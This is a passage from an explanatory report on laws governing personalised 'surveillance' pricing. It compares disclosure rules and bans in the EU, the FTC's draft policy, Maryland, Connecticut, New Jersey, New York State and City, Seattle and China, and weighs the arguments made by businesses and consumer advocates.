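The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires sellers to have a legal ground for using someone's purchase history or device data to set a price, and it lets customers object to profiling for direct marketing. It also restricts fully automated decisions that affect people significantly. Guidance from European data protection authorities gives the example of prices so high that they effectively bar someone from buying, which a 10% surcharge would rarely do. Britain's ban on loyalty premiums is much stricter, but it covers only home and motor insurance.

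The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could tighten the rules on personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the fourth quarter. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the notice requirement is likely to remain the main EU rule on personalised prices for some time.

### New York's label

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and the customer's data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", as Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains. The attorney general first sends a letter that gives the business time to comply. After that, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

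The law's definition of personal data includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific device, so the app would have to label its iPhone prices. Ride-hailing companies don't need the label when they use location data only to calculate a fare from distance and time, but this exemption doesn't cover the make of the phone.

The National Retail Federation challenged the law in court, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing shops to attach a misleading warning to their prices. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), a federal court in New York rejected the challenge. The judge treated the label as factual, and American courts are more willing to let the state require factual statements than opinions.

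The label is accurate but not very informative, because customers see the same words whether they receive a personal discount or pay a personal surcharge. A shop that wants to avoid alarming customers could stop offering both.

### The FTC's draft policy

The FTC would ask for more detail. Its draft statement of 19 August 2026 relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The agency acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. But it argues that shoppers reasonably expect the price on a shelf or product page to be the same for everyone, so a seller that secretly personalises it is likely to deceive them.

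A seller that personalises prices should disclose that it does so, what the personalisation is based on, and which types of data it uses. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. In the FTC's view, a notice would probably be adequate if it told customers that the price reflects their estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases from the same retailer through the same account.

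That hypothetical notice describes a returning-customer premium, so under the draft the shop could charge its VIPs more if it told them why. Few shops would want to publish such a notice, since it would give their best customers a reason to log out or go elsewhere. The disclosure duty might work mainly by deterring sellers from practices they would have to disclose.

The draft leaves open whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the seller fully discloses them. Several of the FTC's examples show why this matters:

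- a higher fare to a medical facility for someone whose data suggest a life-threatening emergency
- a higher room price for a traveller who seems to be going to a funeral
- a higher price for milk delivered to a home with several children
- a higher price for security cameras when court filings show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime

A clear notice would do little to help the passenger on the way to hospital, who has no time to compare fares. Most of the draft's examples involve need or urgency, and none involves a loyalty tier or an expensive phone. The draft also doesn't define personal data, so it is unclear whether the make of a phone would count. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, the statement will not bind companies or courts, and the agency will still have to prove each case under existing law.

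On 28 October 2026 the FTC also ordered nine companies to provide information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency wants to know whether prices vary with personal data or loyalty programme membership, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). The FTC is also asking how ride-hailing and delivery companies calculate what they offer their workers, possibly from information such as a driver's phone use or record of accepting earlier offers. It can ask a court to compel a company that refuses to answer. It has set no public date for its findings.

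### Bans in three states

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all passed bans in 2026. The bans differ most in what they cover and who can sue a seller.

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Most groceries, at shops of at least 15,000 square feet and on delivery services | Goods from any retailer, and delivery services for food shops | Groceries, cleaning items, health and beauty products, pet food |
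| Bans | Using personal data to set a higher price | A customised price based on personal data | Any price that depends on personal data |
| Main exemptions | Loyalty programmes, subscriptions, consent, costs | Discounts on public terms, costs, changes in supply and demand | Discounts on public terms, loyalty programmes, costs |
| In force from | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 August 2027 |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general, after giving the seller 45 days to fix the problem | The attorney general | The attorney general and customers, including in class actions |

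Maryland's law is the weakest. An early version covered all merchants and would have kept prices the same for the whole business day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law*, but legislators removed both provisions. They also exempted loyalty programmes. Consumer Reports warns that the exemption applies even if the loyalty price is higher, so a supermarket could charge Gold members more for eggs.

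The Maryland law also doesn't define a standard price. A shop could list an item at $66, take $6 off for everyone without an iPhone and call the difference a discount, although the outcome would be the same as a 10% surcharge for iPhone owners on a $60 item. A further exemption covers customers who agree to provide personal data in exchange for a price, according to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026). A consent box in an app might be enough to meet this condition.

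Connecticut closes part of this gap. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) requires a discounted price to be verifiably lower than a genuine, publicly available market price. The seller must also post the discount's terms on its website and offer the discount to everyone who meets them. The Gold member could still pay $57 while the newcomer pays $46, because both prices are discounts from a public price of $60 plus delivery. But the shop would have to publish the terms of the welcome coupon.

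The Connecticut ban covers sellers of goods but not most services, so it would not stop the ride-hailing app. The app would only have to show its iPhone customers the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED BY A PRICE SETTING DEVICE USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", where "device" means the seller's software. Unlike New York's label, this notice states that customers are paying more. It is required only for online prices, and insurers and banks are exempt.

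Earlier versions of New Jersey's ban allowed loyalty discounts only if all members received uniform benefits. The last amendments printed in the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026), dated 28 June, instead require that members receive benefits under uniform terms. A shop can then send members different coupons based on their purchases, as long as the same rule applies to everyone. Members must join voluntarily, and the programme must publish its terms and data practices.

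The same amendments removed a minimum award of $50,000 per violation in cases brought by the attorney general, although a client summary by the law firm Skadden (2026) still listed both the $50,000 and the uniform benefits. Skadden also reports that customers can recover three times their losses if the seller acted wilfully. Someone who overpaid 80 cents for eggs could then recover $2.40, so class actions are likely to matter much more than individual suits.

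New Jersey's conditions don't require a shop to give its most loyal members the best terms. A shop could publish a rule that gives a $5 coupon to members who shop once a month and nothing to those who shop every week. Weekly shoppers would then pay a premium for returning more often, and the shop could defend it as a loyalty discount.

How far these laws reach device-based prices depends on their wording. Maryland and New Jersey define personal data as information linked to an identifiable consumer. That would cover information about the phone of someone who has logged in, but a seller could argue that it can't identify an anonymous visitor. Connecticut's ban applies to a price specific to a consumer, and a seller could argue that a surcharge for all iPhone owners is not specific to any of them. New Jersey's law avoids that problem by covering prices that vary between groups.

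### The bill on New York's governor's desk

New York's legislature passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. It covers both goods and services, with exceptions for insurance and decisions based on creditworthiness. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on it. The bill was still unsigned in mid-November, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). Supporters worry that Hochul may weaken its wording in exchange for signing it.

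If the governor signs on the last possible day, the ban will take effect in late June 2027. Penalties would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and courts could order refunds. Only the attorney general could sue, because during negotiations legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue.

The text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) bars a seller from using personal data to change its "reference price". This is the full amount, including mandatory fees, that the seller openly offers to the public for a substantial recent period. The seller can give certain discounts from that price, including discounts based on whether and how often a customer has bought from it before. It must disclose that it uses purchase records this way, and can't combine them with other data about the customer, except whether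 they belong to its loyalty programme.

The welcome coupon passes this test, and so does the Gold member's smaller discount, because the bill expressly allows loyalty tiers based on past purchases. A seller can't charge a VIP more than the reference price, but can charge a VIP more than a newcomer. The iPhone surcharge fails because the bill, like New York's current law, counts data linked to a device as personal data, and no exemption lets a seller use the type of phone to set a discount.

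Online marketplaces face a stricter rule. They can't combine a customer's purchase records from different merchants to set a discount at one of them, except to offer a one-time discount to customers who are new to that merchant. This would limit the advantage that platforms have over the merchants they host.

The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026) lists offers that the ban would make illegal. The Council was writing about an earlier version of the ban, and later amendments dealt with several of its complaints.

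| Offer that the Council expected to lose | Under the version that passed |
|---|---|
| Coupons based on a shopper's own purchases | Allowed if the shop discloses this and uses no other data |
| Birthday discounts | Allowed if customers knowingly gave their date of birth |
| Senior discounts that the shop applies automatically | Allowed if customers gave their age and the shop tells them about the discount |
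| Discounts for subscriptions | Allowed if generally available |
| "We miss you" offers to lapsed customers | Allowed if based on disclosed purchase history |
| An extra 10% off an item left in a cart | Banned, because it depends on browsing |
| Restaurant deals chosen from a user's tastes and location on a delivery app | Mostly banned |

The abandoned-cart coupon is probably the most common offer the bill would still ban. Banning it would hurt shoppers who hesitate because they can't afford the full price, but help those who now pay more because they buy without hesitating.

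### Seattle and New York City

Seattle's mayor signed a ban on surveillance pricing in October 2026. The proposal that the city council took up in August would have stopped large grocery companies from using customers' personal information to set prices (Sundberg, 2026, *Seattle Advances Ban on Surveillance Pricing, Targeting Grocery Giants*). A group funded by Kroger and Albertsons texted residents that the proposal put their loyalty rewards "on the chopping block", a claim that GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* found unsupported.

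New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November to ban pricing based on personal data in all kinds of shops and websites. The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the ban, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. The council says the ban exempts "legitimate and transparent" discounts, including loyalty programmes and student prices. If courts interpret this exemption in line with New York State's bill, a Gold member of a loyalty programme could still pay more than a new customer.

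To support its case, the council cited a whistleblower at a large ride-hailing company who alleged that the app charged customers more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley's report doesn't name the company or give any data, so outsiders can't check the claim. If it is true, the ban would almost certainly apply, because a battery reading is data about a particular customer's phone.

### China's test of identical conditions

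Chinese law regulates price discrimination itself more than its disclosure. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids companies from using them to set unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue.

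Article 18 of China's E-Commerce Law of 2019 covers steering. A seller that tailors search results to someone's interests or habits must also offer results that don't depend on personal traits. A Chinese site that showed Mac users more expensive hotels, as Orbitz did, would have to let them see the ordinary list too.

Since July 2024, regulations under China's consumer protection law have also barred sellers from secretly charging different prices for the same item under the same transaction conditions. Measures that took effect on 1 February 2026 govern the rules online platforms write for their users and forbid price discrimination through big data. Pricing rules for internet platforms took effect on 10 April the same year.

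Whether a platform may charge loyal customers more depends on whether they count as being in the same conditions as other customers. Under China's antitrust guidelines for platforms, published in February 2021, differences in transaction history, preferences or spending habits don't put customers in different conditions. The guidelines do allow discounts on a new user's first purchase within a reasonable period, and random pricing under fair and non-discriminatory rules.

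On that reading, the welcome coupon is legal in China but a lasting premium for Gold members is not. The shop would also have trouble justifying a permanent rule that sends coupons only to infrequent buyers. But the guidelines apply only to platforms that dominate their market. Regulators may read the consumer rules the same way, but they don't have to.

An iPhone surcharge looks harder to defend. The cost of a ride doesn't depend on the rider's phone, and a secret surcharge would fall under the 2024 regulations as well as Article 24. Sellers would have a better argument for an app-only discount, because anybody can install the app.

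The best-known penalties don't show how regulators would apply these rules. Ms Hu's case against Ctrip depended on the company's concealment of a third-party agent. The same company, Trip.com, received a penalty in July 2026 for the terms it imposed on hotels, not for the prices it showed loyal customers.

### What customers would lose with a ban

Business groups argue that bans take away discounts. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*, opponents of a similar bill testified that digital coupons save the average household over $1,400 a year, including $300 on groceries, and that low-income families with children use coupons most. These totals include coupons that anyone can use, which the laws in the other states exempt, so only part of the savings is at risk.

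Uber makes a more specific objection to New York City's ban. Uber Eats lets restaurants target discounts using people's searches and past orders. Josh Gold, an Uber spokesperson, told Kim that small restaurants with little money for marketing would find it harder to reach customers than national chains would. This is plausible, because a chain can advertise a public discount widely. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the law would not affect discounts, but a discount based on someone's searches depends on personal data.

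New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, said that "deals are fine" but surcharges that rely on surveillance are not, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Business Council of New York State also accepts that companies shouldn't use personal data to charge anyone more than the standard price.

The main problem with this apparent agreement is that the seller sets the standard price. A seller that may only offer discounts can raise its list price and send coupons to the buyers who won't pay it, as in the earlier example with the $100 item and the $40 coupon. Nobody then pays more than the public price, but the keen buyers pay more than the old uniform price.

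Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Chain Store Age that Connecticut's law may lead businesses to think they can raise list prices and then offer personal discounts based on perceived willingness to pay. Requiring a genuine public price limits fake discounts, but it doesn't stop a seller from setting that price high. New York's bill would require the seller to offer the price openly for a while, but wouldn't require any sales at that price.

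UFCW 3000, a union that represents grocery workers in Seattle, opposes individual prices whether they are higher or lower. One of its members told GeekWire that neighbours would notice the difference and staff would have to deal with angry customers. A complete ban would be easier to enforce, since a court wouldn't have to decide which price was the real one. It would also take away the gains of people like the ZipRecruiter customers who would have paid less under individual prices, though those gains were smaller in total than the other customers' losses.

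Having to publish the terms may reduce the premium that returning customers pay, even where the premium is legal. In the earlier example of a seller whom each customer visits twice, using purchase records raised profit only if customers didn't know the rule. If a shop has to post "$40 off if you haven't bought for three months", its best customers learn to wait for the discount. This protection depends on customers reading the terms, and most may not.

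Retailers also argue that bans address a practice that doesn't exist. Lars Erickson of the Seattle Metro Chamber of Commerce told the city council that local retailers had been clear that they don't do it, and that "price variation is not proof of surveillance pricing" (KNKX, 2026). The second point is right, as the Instacart tests showed. But if shops don't personalise prices, a ban would require little of them beyond checking their software, though they would risk mistaken lawsuits, especially in New Jersey, where customers can sue.

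Supporters of bans reply that customers used to have the advantage of being essentially anonymous when a shop set its prices. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that estimating people's willingness to pay takes this advantage away. Disclosure doesn't restore it, because someone who reads that an algorithm used their data still can't find out what the price would have been without that data.

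### Enforcement so far

There is little enforcement to judge these laws by. The bans in Maryland and Connecticut are two months old, New Jersey's has not taken effect, and no penalty under New York's disclosure law appears to have become public in its first year. Consumer advocates quoted in States Newsroom's *States begin banning ‘surveillance pricing’ that uses personal data to charge more* (2026) say violations are also hard to detect. Maryland gives a seller 45 days to correct a violation without penalty, so a shop there has little reason to comply before the attorney general finds one.

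Older consumer laws can sometimes be used against algorithmic pricing. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by several California district attorneys over prices in its app that changed with the customer's location. Smalley writes that the app showed lower prices in the car park than inside the shop, while Kim, describing a news investigation into the same app, reports the opposite, with a television at $499 inside and $599 outside. Either way, customers could find the difference by checking the app inside and outside the shop, but they have no similarly simple test for a premium based on years of purchases.

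New Jersey's private lawsuits could help with this. Shoppers will still need some reason to suspect that they paid more than others, but once a case gets past its early stages, their lawyers can demand the shop's pricing records, which no outside audit can obtain.
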